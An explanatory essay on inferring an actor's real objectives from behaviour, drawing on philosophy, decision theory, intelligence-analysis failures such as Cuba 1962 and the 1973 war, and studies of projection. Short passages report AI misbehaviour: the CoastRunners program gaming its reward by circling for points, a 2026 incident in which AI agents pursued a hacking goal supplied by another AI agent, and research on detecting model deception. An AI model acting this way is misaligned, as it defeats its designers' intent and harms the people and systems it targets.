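# Inferring an Actor's Real Objectives from Its Behaviour

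## What is being inferred, and from what

Inferring an actor's objectives from its behaviour means using what it does to work out what it is trying to bring about. The *actor* may be a person, group, state, animal or machine, and the *observer* is whoever draws the inference. An *objective* is what the actor's choices are directed at, in the form of a ranking of outcomes or a numerical score for them. Economists infer objectives when they estimate what shoppers want from what they buy, and political scientists do so when they use voting records to place legislators on a scale. Computer scientists record a skilled driver to recover the driver's goals. Intelligence analysts make the same kind of inference when they follow a foreign army's movements, usually with less data.

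Inferring an actor's objectives is hardest when the actor professes an aim that the observer finds strange. Suppose a militia holds a mountain valley and takes a toll from every vehicle at a bridge on the only road through it. The militia's leaders say they took up arms to protect a shrine at the head of the valley. Officials in the capital think the militia fights for the tolls and that the shrine is a story for recruits and foreign journalists. Both accounts fit the facts. Tolls pay the men who guard the shrine, and pilgrims pay tolls on their way to it, so a militia that cared only about the shrine or only about the tolls would have reason to protect both. The officials want to know the militia's real aim before they make an offer, because a guarantee for the shrine might satisfy a militia that cares about it but not one that fights for tolls.

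### Four ingredients of behaviour

What an actor does depends on its options, beliefs, objective and way of deciding. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) finds a similar structure in explanations of action across the social sciences, which assume that an actor has a choice between options, evaluates them in light of its goals, and picks one on that basis. Beliefs affect the evaluation because an actor can only weigh what it expects each option to lead to.

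Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office has none. Economists represent an actor's preferences as *utilities*, numbers that are higher for outcomes the actor prefers more, and its beliefs as probabilities. In the simplest theory, the actor takes the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the actor thinks it is. Suppose coffee has a utility of 10 for Franz, the walk −2, and staying at his desk 0. If he is 90 per cent sure of finding coffee, going has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so he goes. If he likes coffee just as much but has heard that the machine is broken and puts the chance at 10 per cent, going has an expected utility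 of 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so he stays. Utilities have no natural unit, and doubling them all would not change his choices. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that desire, unlike probability, has no obvious absolute scale.

The observer usually sees only the behaviour and some of the options, and can be misled by whatever is hidden. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that she likes wasabi will predict her next meal badly. The observer can also be wrong about the options, either because the actor turned down an offer the observer never heard of or because the two divide up the same options differently. *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) gives the example of a red triangle, which one person thinks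 of as a triangle and another as a red object.

The way of deciding is whatever turns beliefs and an objective into an act, whether that is calculation, habit, reflex or a committee vote. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine a man who has seen a coin come up heads six times in a row. He arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he arranges the reverse. If he commits the gambler's fallacy and believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely, he must prefer blueberries, because he attaches them to the result he expects. But if he just enjoys betting on a change in the coin, his choices don't show which berry he prefers.

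It is sometimes unclear whether behaviour involves any plan. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then goes out and plays. It may mean to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the likelier explanation. Their main concern is language models. They consider a model's beliefs and goals difficult to establish at best, and at worst possibly underdetermined, so that no evidence would settle what they are.

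Suppose the militia posts twice as many men at the bridge as at the shrine, and the officials take this as proof of greed. The leaders may instead expect any attack on the shrine to come up the road, and so defend it at the bridge. Or the priests may forbid weapons in the precinct, which rules out a large garrison there. Or the commander may have inherited the deployment and never reconsidered it. To infer the objective from the deployment, the officials also need to know what the leaders believed, what options they had, and how the deployment was decided. Where they lack evidence, they have to make assumptions, and a mistake about any of these things will look like a discovery about what the militia wants.

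A few observers have more evidence than behaviour alone. Chalmers distinguishes interpretation that uses only a system's inputs and outputs from interpretation that also uses its internal mechanism. Nobody can inspect a militia's internal mechanism in this way, but the engineers of an AI system can know almost everything about the computation it runs. This gives them only a limited advantage, since Chalmers wrote in 2025 that there was not yet a broad and reliable technique for identifying a system's beliefs and goals from such knowledge.

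### Stated, predictive and real objectives

The *stated goal* is the objective the actor says it has, which for the militia is the safety of the shrine. An observer who ignores the speeches and looks for the objective that best predicts the militia's choices may find a different one. For example, the observer might correctly predict its patrols nine weeks in ten by assuming that it maximises toll income. The militia's real objective could be different from both. Its leaders might above all want the capital to leave them alone, and value both the shrine and the tolls for the independence they bring.

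A predictive objective is reliable only in circumstances like those it was inferred from. Toll income may forecast the patrols well in quiet years because nobody threatens the shrine then, but the first shell to land near the shrine could make the forecast fail. Stating a goal can also change what the actor wants. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that language often makes people declare wants more exact than the ones they had, and that someone who keeps their word then acquires an interest in getting precisely what they declared. A militia that has publicly sworn to defend a shrine has a reason to defend it that it may have lacked before, if only because its recruits would not forgive a broken oath.

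### What "real" can mean

Philosophers disagree about what would make it true that the militia *really* fights for the shrine. Some hold that an objective is real if attributing it to the actor is a reliable and compact way to predict its behaviour. Others hold that an objective is a mental state that helps to cause the actor's behaviour, and that successful prediction is only evidence for it.

Dennett gave the predictive view its best-known form. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the thing's composition and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, the observer ignores its composition and assumes it works as its makers intended, as when someone sees an alarm clock set for seven and expects it to ring then. The *intentional stance* is for things too complicated to predict in either of these ways. The observer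 decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute to the agent the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. For desires, he starts with basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the agent believes are the best means to them. Attributing a false belief or a self-destructive desire requires a special explanation of how the agent acquired it.

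Dennett admits that the stance fits even a lectern, which behaves just like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He rules the lectern out because the attribution predicts nothing new. People already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The officials in the capital are open to the same objection if they wait to see what the militia does and then attribute it to greed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, states the condition more generally. For philosophers like Dennett, a system has desires only if interpreting it as having them explains it better than describing it as a physical object or an artefact would.

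Dennett also argues that objectives exist even for observers who could predict behaviour from physics alone. He imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker placing an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If they fail to see that countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed something objective. A decade later, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) made the idea precise with pictures of 900 black and white dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a shorter description will do, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions, the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has spotted it. An objective is a shorter description in this sense, as when "It guards the tolls, except in these four weeks" replaces a diary of several years.

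This definition lets the same data contain more than one real pattern. Dennett describes two observers, Brown and Jones, with rival accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree on most things and have equally good records, but each sometimes fails where the other succeeds, and each observer dismisses the failures as noise. They may even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself. Dennett holds that both patterns can be real, and that no deeper fact makes one of them the truth about her. In *True Believers* he thought such ties were practically negligible for human beings, and he compared the problem to codebreaking, where a longer ciphertext makes it less likely that two unrelated decipherments both make sense. Simple systems allow more interpretations. A bare thermostat mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, and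 the number of workable readings shrinks only as it gains more senses and more things to do. Dennett was no more confident in 2018, when, in remarks quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he allowed that one interpretation sometimes turns out substantially better in the end, but added "don't count on it".

Defenders of the other view compare objectives to electrons, which exist even though nobody observes them directly. Dietrich and List argue for this view against a school in economics that treats preferences as mere redescriptions of behaviour. The school is influential in work on *revealed preference*, the method of inferring how someone ranks options from what they chose when others were available. Dietrich and List reply that the evidence for a theory is different from its content. Archaeologists, for example,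 dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Beck sets out a further argument, about causation. If a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, then "she ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" amounts to saying that she ordered it because she ordered it.

List keeps Dennett's procedure but treats success with the intentional stance as an indicator of goals, much as a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive but does not constitute the ability. This does not require the strongest form of realism, which Dennett ascribes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and on which beliefs are things in the head like cells or viruses. As Beck explains, a *functionalist* identifies a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it leads to, regardless of what it is made of. On that view, machines, and perhaps organisations, could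 have objectives.

An observer often doesn't need to settle this dispute. As long as "shrine" and "tolls" predict different behaviour in some situation, both camps will accept the same observations as relevant. They disagree when two objectives fit everything the actor does and would do. Dennett could stop there, while a realist would keep looking for the state that causes the behaviour, in the minutes of the militia's council or the circuits of a machine. This difference matters less to the officials than it might seem, because they want to know how the militia will answer an offer that nobody has made before. On either view, a summary of last year's patrols is a poor guide to that.

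### When the actor is a coalition

Both views are easiest to apply when there is a single objective to find. Economists extend the theory of choice to firms and other corporate bodies, as Dietrich and List note, and an organisation with a settled decision procedure may behave much as one person would. A militia may have no such procedure. Suppose that the priests control deployments in the pilgrimage season and the men who run the bridge control them for the rest of the year. Each faction knows what it wants, but the militia sends its reserves to the shrine in June and to the bridge in October in the face of identical threats, and no fixed ranking of the two sites would produce that pattern. An observer who averages the record will conclude that the militia cares moderately about both sites, which may be true of none of its members. The stated goal of such a body can simply be the one aim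 that every faction will tolerate hearing in public.

An objective can also come from outside the actor that pursues it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, cites an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which another AI agent, not a human, had given them. A foreign paymaster could likewise supply the militia's objective.

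### Objectives over time

Franz makes a single choice, but the militia chooses every week, and what it does one week can change its options the next. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward, has terms for describing such repeated choices. The *environment* consists of the situations that can arise, the actions available in them, and how actions lead from one situation to the next. In the valley, the militia might hold both sites, only one, or neither, and taking guards off the bridge raises the chance that it will hold only the shrine next week. A *policy* is a complete rule for what the actor does in each situation, but it doesn't specify the actor's objective. For a militia that holds both sites, one policy is "While both sites are quiet, keep most of the men on the bridge; if either comes under attack, send everyone there."

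A *reward function* represents an actor's goal by giving a number to each situation or step. Chalmers is willing to credit even a thermostat with the goal of keeping the room at 70 degrees. One could write this goal as a reward of 0 when the room is at 70 and −1 for every degree away from it, so a room at 60 scores −10. The actor's objective is to make its total reward over time as large as possible.

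The total depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a reward one step later as a fraction of its value now. Suppose a ferryman earns 100 coins a week. With a discount factor of 0.9, next week's 100 coins are worth 90 today, the following week's are worth 81, and an endless run of weeks, including this one, is worth 1,000. With a factor of 0.5, the endless run is worth only 200. If a rival offers 500 coins for the ferry, the ferryman will refuse if his factor is 0.9 and sell if it is 0.5, although he wants only coins in both cases. An observer who assumed that all ferrymen are patient might wrongly conclude from the sale that this one had grown to dislike the river.

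That observer has a problem of identifiability. An objective is *identifiable* when no other objective allowed by the observer's assumptions would have produced the same observations. Suppose a guest can have tea or coffee and takes tea every morning. If the observer assumes that she takes whichever she likes better, her ranking of the two is identifiable, but how much better she likes tea is not, and neither is her opinion of cocoa, which wasn't available. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the recovery of a reward function from observed behaviour, has the same problem on a larger scale. There are proofs that even an actor's complete policy in one environment can be consistent with many reward functions. The officials in the capital know much less than the militia's complete policy. They have a few years of patrols and toll receipts, from a period when protecting the shrine and collecting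 the tolls called for much the same conduct.

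## Listing possible aims without assuming the actor is like us

To infer which aim explains an actor's behaviour, an observer needs a list of possible aims. Suppose the official listing the militia's possible aims grew up in the capital, where nobody he knows would spend a winter on a hillside for a shrine. He writes down tolls, smuggling and revenge on the provincial governor, and either leaves the shrine out or adds it as a formality. This is *projection*, the assumption that the actor wants, fears or reasons as the observer would. It biases his conclusion before he reads any patrol reports, because he can't count any report as evidence for an aim that isn't on his list.

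Intelligence analysts call the same error *mirror-imaging*. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) defines it as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. In 1977, US agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about South Africa, dismissed it because they thought Pretoria had no enemy it could effectively use a nuclear weapon on. In 1998, analysts expected fear of American sanctions to keep India's new government from testing a nuclear weapon, but India tested one anyway. Heuer argues that the American view of another country's interests usually has no bearing on what that country will do. He accepts that analysts with no insight into the other side may have no alternative to mirror-imaging,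 but says they should not put much confidence in the result.

### How a low starting probability resists evidence

The cost of projection can be calculated. Suppose an official thinks the militia wants either the shrine or the tolls, and gives the shrine a probability of 0.1. This starting figure is his *prior*. Guarding the shrine then becomes costlier, perhaps because of snipers, and the militia stays. The official thinks it would stay with probability 0.8 if it wanted the shrine and 0.2 if it wanted the tolls. Bayes' rule tells him to multiply each aim's prior by the probability of what happened under that aim, and then to divide by the total:

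0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31

A second event of the same kind raises the figure to 0.64, and a third to 0.88. After the third event, an official who began at 0.5 would be at 0.98, and one who began at 0.001 would be at only 0.06. If the prior is zero, the numerator is always zero, so no amount of evidence can raise the probability.

The three events count as separate evidence only if they are independent. If the commander gave one order in the autumn to hold the shrine until spring, the official has learned roughly as much from three costly months as from one. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are also his own guesses, which projection can distort. If he decides after the event that a toll-gatherer would also have stayed to avoid looking weak, he will treat what happened as equally likely under both aims, and his probabilities won't change. Observers can explain away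 a long series of surprises this way without noticing.

An aim that is missing from the list causes a different problem. Suppose the militia wants the capital to leave it alone, and holds the shrine because government troops would move in if it left. The official's arithmetic is the same as before, so he ends up 88 per cent sure that the militia is fighting for the shrine. He offers to have the national police protect it, which the militia can't accept because that would bring in government forces. Reserving some probability for "an aim I haven't thought of" would have made him less sure. But it is hard to say how likely an unknown aim makes any particular event, so the reserve is more useful as a reminder to keep looking for other aims than as a term in the calculation.

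### What people infer from themselves

Laboratory evidence for projection goes back to *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), which reported four studies in which people overestimated how common their own responses were. In the best-known study, the researchers asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's", and about half refused. According to the magazine Discover, those who agreed then guessed on average that 62 per cent of people would do the same, while those who refused guessed that only 33 per cent would agree. The size of the effect depends on how many choices people have to make and whether they choose before or after guessing, according to *False Consensus Effect*, a summary by the open research network FORRT.

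The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that much of this reasoning is sound. A student who knows nothing about the others still knows her own answer. Suppose she starts by treating every possible share of willing students, from none to all, as equally likely. Her own yes is more probable if the share is high, so she should now lean towards high shares, and Bayes' rule puts her best estimate at two-thirds. A student who says no should estimate one-third. The students' guesses of 62 and 33 per cent are close to these figures. The two groups disagree because they have different evidence, and students in either group would have been wrong to ignore their own answers.

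People give their own answers more weight than Dawes's argument justifies. Someone who learns how a randomly chosen stranger answered should give that answer as much weight as her own, but in experiments people give their own more. More important here, one's own answer is good evidence about other people only if one is, in effect, a random draw from the same population. Students guessing about fellow students meet this condition fairly well. The official in the capital has different training, a different faith and a salary, so what he would do in the valley is little evidence of what the militia will do. In places where his own reactions are the poorest guide, he most needs outside evidence but often has none.

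### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

Governments have published enough about some of their own misjudgements for outsiders to check whether projection caused them. In the summer of 1962 Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba rose steeply. *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a CIA estimate dated 19 September, concluded that Moscow's main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The analysts granted that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable military advantage by installing medium and intermediate range missiles there, but they judged that this would be incompatible with Soviet practice so far, and that even a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

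The analysts had therefore put the missiles on their list. They also seem to have been right, or nearly right, about the aim. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a review of the case in the CIA's journal, draws on the historian John Lewis Gaddis's view that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion and treated the strategic value of the missiles as secondary. Khrushchev calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. The veteran CIA analyst Jack Davis gives a different account in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. In his account, Khrushchev was protecting his own position and thought it safer to defy Washington than to refuse his generals, who wanted a quick way to reduce the American nuclear lead. In both versions the missiles served an aim that an American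 could easily understand, but the analysts failed to foresee the risk that Khrushchev would take to achieve it.

Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He was irritated by critics who said he should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes, and compared them to people who tell pastry cooks about wheat flour. His Soviet experts had tried to reason like the leadership in Moscow. They had relied on how cautiously it had behaved in earlier crises, which is evidence about the actor and not about the observer. The analysts behind an earlier American estimate, which the Hoover Institution quotes, had likewise weighed the value of such bases "in Soviet eyes". Kent's experts also had almost no other evidence. Out of more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba, the CIA's inspector general later found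 eight that pointed to missiles, and none of the eight had arrived by 19 September.

The analysts did, however, project one American belief onto Moscow. They knew how angry Americans were about Castro, and assumed that Moscow knew it too. Smith finds no sign in Kent's account that anyone tested this assumption, and describes the analysts' model of a Soviet leader as "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". Kent nearly conceded the point when he wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He and his colleagues stretched the principle of charity, the rule of interpreting others as largely reasonable, to include assuming that others are well informed about America. So projection explains part of the failure, although the analysts projected a belief rather than a want. Much of the rest is due to thin evidence and trust in precedent. John McCone, the director of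 the CIA, had no better reports than his analysts, but he had expected missiles since August because he started from a different prior.

### Israel and Egypt, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had begun to mobilise its reserves only that morning. At about half past four that morning, Israeli military intelligence warned that an attack would come at six in the evening. It came at two in the afternoon. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, blamed the failure mainly on a doctrine that the intelligence branch called "the conception". According to this doctrine, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on the ground, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The branch received many warnings in the days before the war, but it interpreted the unprecedented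 Egyptian deployment as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive, and kept rating the probability of war as "low" or even "lower than low".

The conception came from good intelligence about what Egypt's leaders believed they needed, not from Israeli officers asking what they would do in Cairo, so it was not mirror-imaging in Heuer's sense. It was accurate for some years. Then President Anwar Sadat changed his plan and settled for a limited war, in which his army would seize a strip of the Sinai peninsula under the protection of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and so restart negotiations over the rest. The commission found that the conception had by then become obsolete in practice. An observer can make this mistake even about an actor he once understood well, and studying the actor's past more closely won't help if the past is what misleads him.

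Projection is easier to find on the American side. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a history published with declassified documents, lists a "rational actor" fallacy among the common explanations of the failure. Western analysts tended to think that neither Sadat nor the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, would start a war he expected to lose. The war did make little military sense, but Egypt could lose on the battlefield and still restore Arab prestige or force other powers to press for a settlement. Davis adds that Sadat was convinced he would fall from power if he didn't risk war.

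But American analysts had thought of this aim. The same collection includes an estimate from May 1973, whose drafters wrote that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". By October the idea had lost its influence. The agencies still considered major hostilities unlikely in a memorandum of 4 October, and in a document dated the day the war began, they wrote that an Egyptian attack made little sense. The CIA concedes in its introduction to the documents that its main analytical directorate did not explore the possibility that leaders might go to war for political ends at the risk of losing. The misjudgement also had more ordinary causes. Sadat had threatened war several times before without acting, the CIA was being reorganised, and the Americans assumed that Israel would know if it was in danger.

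Davis quotes a supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts, whose team had decided not to panic until they saw X. When X happened, they decided to wait for Y, and then for Z, and by the time they saw Z the war had begun. If X had really been improbable under their favoured explanation, an exercise, seeing it should have made them less confident in that explanation. Instead, they decided each time that what they had seen was compatible with an exercise after all, much as the official decided that a toll-gatherer would also have stayed at the shrine. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, which found that whenever reports of preparations conflicted with an assumption about the enemy's strategy, the side about to be attacked kept the assumption.

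### Calling the actor mad or evil

Observers who notice that an actor is not like them often make the opposite mistake and decide that it is irrational or malicious. Ross, Greene and House's subjects made both errors. They saw choices like their own as normal, and thought that people who chose otherwise were revealing something about their personalities. In the valley, the official who can't imagine caring about a shrine may conclude that the militia's leaders are fanatics.

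This is a case of the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain behaviour by an actor's character and to underrate its circumstances. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, describe an experiment in which some students made up difficult quiz questions about their own interests and put them to other students. Onlookers who knew how the game worked still rated the questioners as far more knowledgeable than the students answering. Observers make this error partly because they can't see most of the circumstances that the actor can. In foreign affairs, the observer's own actions may be among those circumstances. CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), a chapter of Heuer's book, notes that governments tend to regard their own actions as unprovocative, so when another state reacts badly, they attribute it to that state's nature. For example,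 the officials in the capital may have forgotten that they moved artillery to the mouth of the valley last spring.

People are especially likely to see malice in an opponent. In *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict*, Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) reported five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants thought their own side in the conflict was motivated more by love of its own group than by hatred of the other, and that the opposing side was motivated more by hatred. Israelis who showed more of this bias also tended to believe that the conflict would be harder to settle. In this case, projection would have helped, because assuming that their opponents were like themselves would have brought participants closer to the opponents' own account of their motives, though that account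 may be flattering too.

An observer can keep madness and malice on the list of possible aims, but should ask what each predicts, as with any other entry. A militia that hated the capital for its own sake would sometimes give up money or safety to harm it. A militia that guards a shrine and fires only on people who approach it does not fit that description, whatever it preaches. It is harder to get predictions from "mad", which observers apply after the fact to whatever they failed to foresee, as with the desires attributed to Dennett's lectern. A more specific diagnosis can be useful. For example, "the commander believes that the saint will turn away bullets" implies that he will leave his flank open.

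### Animals and machines

An observer has even less reason to treat himself as a random draw from the same population when the actor is an animal or a machine. Dog owners often see guilt in a lowered head and averted eyes. In *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"*, Alexandra Horowitz (2009) had the owners of 14 dogs tell them not to eat a treat and then leave the room. She varied whether the dog could eat the treat and what the owner believed had happened. The dogs showed no more of the guilty look when they had disobeyed than when they had not. They showed more of it when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a greater effect on dogs that had obeyed, so the look was a response to an angry owner. Dogs do resemble people in some ways. Both are mammals and have inherited similar machinery for hunger and fear, so an observer's own case is weak evidence about a dog's fear and very weak evidence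 about its conscience.

A machine need not share human aims. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, described a program that they had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average. The program was very good at collecting points, but a spectator who assumed that anything steering a racing boat wants to win would not have listed that aim, and would have thought the program very bad at the game.

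Dennett's list of basic desires, such as survival and food, is therefore a better starting point for animals than for machines. Evolution gave animals these desires, but whether a program has any of them depends on how people built and trained it. Observers are more tempted to project human motives onto language models because the models talk like people. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about fear or ambition whether or not it has anything that works like those motives. Because such sentences are about equally probable either way, they should barely change an observer's mind, by the same arithmetic used for the militia.

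### Remedies and their tests

Warning people about projection does little good. Davis repeats a comparison with optical illusions, which look the same even after someone has explained them. He and Smith both recommend procedures that force analysts to set out their reasoning where others can inspect it. The best known is Heuer's *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then works along each row, judging how well the evidence fits each hypothesis. The militia's speeches about the shrine would fit the shrine, the tolls and independence equally well, so the analyst can't use that row to choose between them. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which isn't always the one with the most evidence for it.

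Arkes and Kajdasz observed in 2011 that few people had tested how well this technique works in intelligence analysis. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019) reports a later trial by Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel, who randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on the same problem with or without the technique. The analysts trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that the technique reduced their bias towards a favoured hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Even when analysts follow it perfectly, the table can only compare the hypotheses that someone has listed, so an official who never thought of independence will compare only the other two.

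A simpler exercise, writing down a reason against one's own answer, has better support. Arkes and Kajdasz describe an experiment by Asher Koriat and colleagues, who gave people two-option questions and asked how sure they were of their answers. People who first had to write down a reason for their answer were as overconfident as those who wrote nothing, presumably because they had already been thinking of such reasons. Those who had to write down a reason *against* it judged their chances of being right much more accurately. Heuer suggests a similar exercise for finding new hypotheses, in which the analyst imagines that a perfectly reliable source has told him his assumption is false, and then explains how that could be. For example, an official who assumes the militia wants money could imagine being told that it has just turned down twice its annual toll income in return for leaving the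 valley. He would then have to think of something else it wants.

Heuer also recommends playing the adversary's part, and insists that people have to act out the roles in a group rather than just imagine how a foreign leader would think. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested the difference in *Role Thinking* (2011), using descriptions of nine real conflicts. Random guessing would have picked the parties' actual decision 28 per cent of the time. Students who thought hard about each party's point of view were right 33 per cent of the time, and a more expert group 31 per cent. But when groups of students took the roles and argued the conflict out, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. Interaction seems to help because each player has to respond to moves he wouldn't have thought of alone.

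The experiment doesn't remove Kent's doubts about this method. He knew of an intelligence service that recruited former Communists to an imitation Kremlin staff. They were soon producing impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored such solutions. Role-players need a good description of the people they are playing, and Green and Armstrong supplied one. Officials who mistake the militia's leaders for bandits will play them as bandits, and will learn how bandits would negotiate rather than how those leaders would.

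Someone who knows the country is the obvious source of a better description. In Heuer's South African case, the people who dismissed the test site tended to be those who knew least, which suggests that knowledge protects against the crudest mirror-imaging. But experts can absorb the outlook of the government they study. When Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists thought the Chinese were being provocative, and its China specialists blamed the Russians. Experts also tend to be slow to notice when an actor changes. Arkes and Kajdasz cite Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from 284 professionals over several years and found that simple rules, such as expecting past frequencies to continue, predicted better than they did. Canadian intelligence analysts did considerably better in a study by Mandel. They were answering questions they had worked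 on for a long time, and their colleagues and superiors reviewed their judgements.

Observers can also judge motives more accurately when they have an incentive to. In the last of their studies, Waytz, Young and Ginges offered Democrats and Republicans money for correctly judging the other party's motives, and the bias shrank. At least part of the error therefore came from not trying. The officials in the capital have a stronger incentive than a few dollars, since they could lose the valley if they are wrong. But they may also have a reason not to examine the motives closely, because it is easier to ask parliament for troops to fight bandits than to fight pilgrims.

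## Separating what the actor wants from what it believes

Suppose the capital offers the militia a large sum to leave the valley, and the militia refuses. Its answer depends on how far it trusts the capital to pay as well as on what it wants. Let staying be worth 4 to the militia, and leaving without payment be worth nothing. A militia that cares little for money might value the sum at 3 and think it 90 per cent likely to arrive, which makes the offer worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A militia that badly wants money might value the sum at 10 but think it only 30 per cent likely to arrive, which makes the offer worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. Both would stay, so an official can infer from the refusal only that the probability of payment times the value of the sum is less than 4, not that the militia cares little for money.

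Offering more money doesn't help the official tell the two accounts apart. If the capital doubles the sum, and this doubles its value to the militia, the offer is worth 5.4 on one account and 6.0 on the other, and the militia leaves either way. The official needs to change one factor and leave the other alone. Suppose a neighbouring state guarantees the original sum, so that the militia now puts the chance of payment at 0.9 whichever account is true. If the militia cares little for money, the offer is still worth 2.7 and the militia stays. If it wants money, the offer is worth 9 and it leaves.

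The test works only if the militia believes the guarantee. If it suspects the neighbour of colluding with the capital, its estimate will stay at 0.3, it will refuse again, and the official will wrongly conclude that money doesn't influence it. The figure of 4 for staying also depends on what the militia believes, because the valley is worth less to a militia that expects to lose it by spring.

### Lewis and Karl

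Philosophers call the general form of this problem *radical interpretation*. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how, and how far, the physical facts determine the mental ones, and wasn't proposing a method for real investigations. But practical observers rely on much the same principles, with far less information.

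Two of Lewis's six principles mostly determine which beliefs and desires the observer attributes to Karl. Under the *rationalization principle*, the observer credits Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of expected utility, Karl's action should be at least as good as any alternative. Both accounts of the militia's refusal satisfy this principle. To choose between them, the observer needs the *principle of charity*, under which he represents Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to believe and want. Lewis admitted that the observer has only his own opinion of what that is, but thought it would be no better to use an opinion the observer doesn't hold.

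Lewis preferred a version of charity that allows for Karl and the observer having led different lives, over a crude version that would credit Karl with the observer's own beliefs and desires. The observer looks for one way of learning from evidence that would lead to roughly his own beliefs, given what he has seen, and to the beliefs he ascribes to Karl, given what Karl has seen. He also looks for one set of basic values that would produce both men's desires, given their different beliefs. The match is only approximate, because training can alter a person's values and way of learning. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

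In the valley, the officials can apply this version of charity by looking up how well the capital has kept its promises. If the capital has broken two of its last three agreements with highland groups, a reasonable militia would put the chance of payment near 0.3, so the militia's refusal is weak evidence about its interest in money. If the capital has always paid, the refusal is better evidence that the militia wants something else.

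Donald Davidson faced a similar trade-off between belief and meaning. A villager who shouts a word on seeing a lion may mean "lion" and be right, or mean "goat" and be mistaken. Davidson's interpreter assigns meanings that make the speaker, in a phrase Lewis quotes, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter must first know which sentences the speaker holds true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that Davidson later proposed to find this out by observing which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true. The interpreter could then apply decision theory to the pattern of preferences before knowing what any of the sentences mean.

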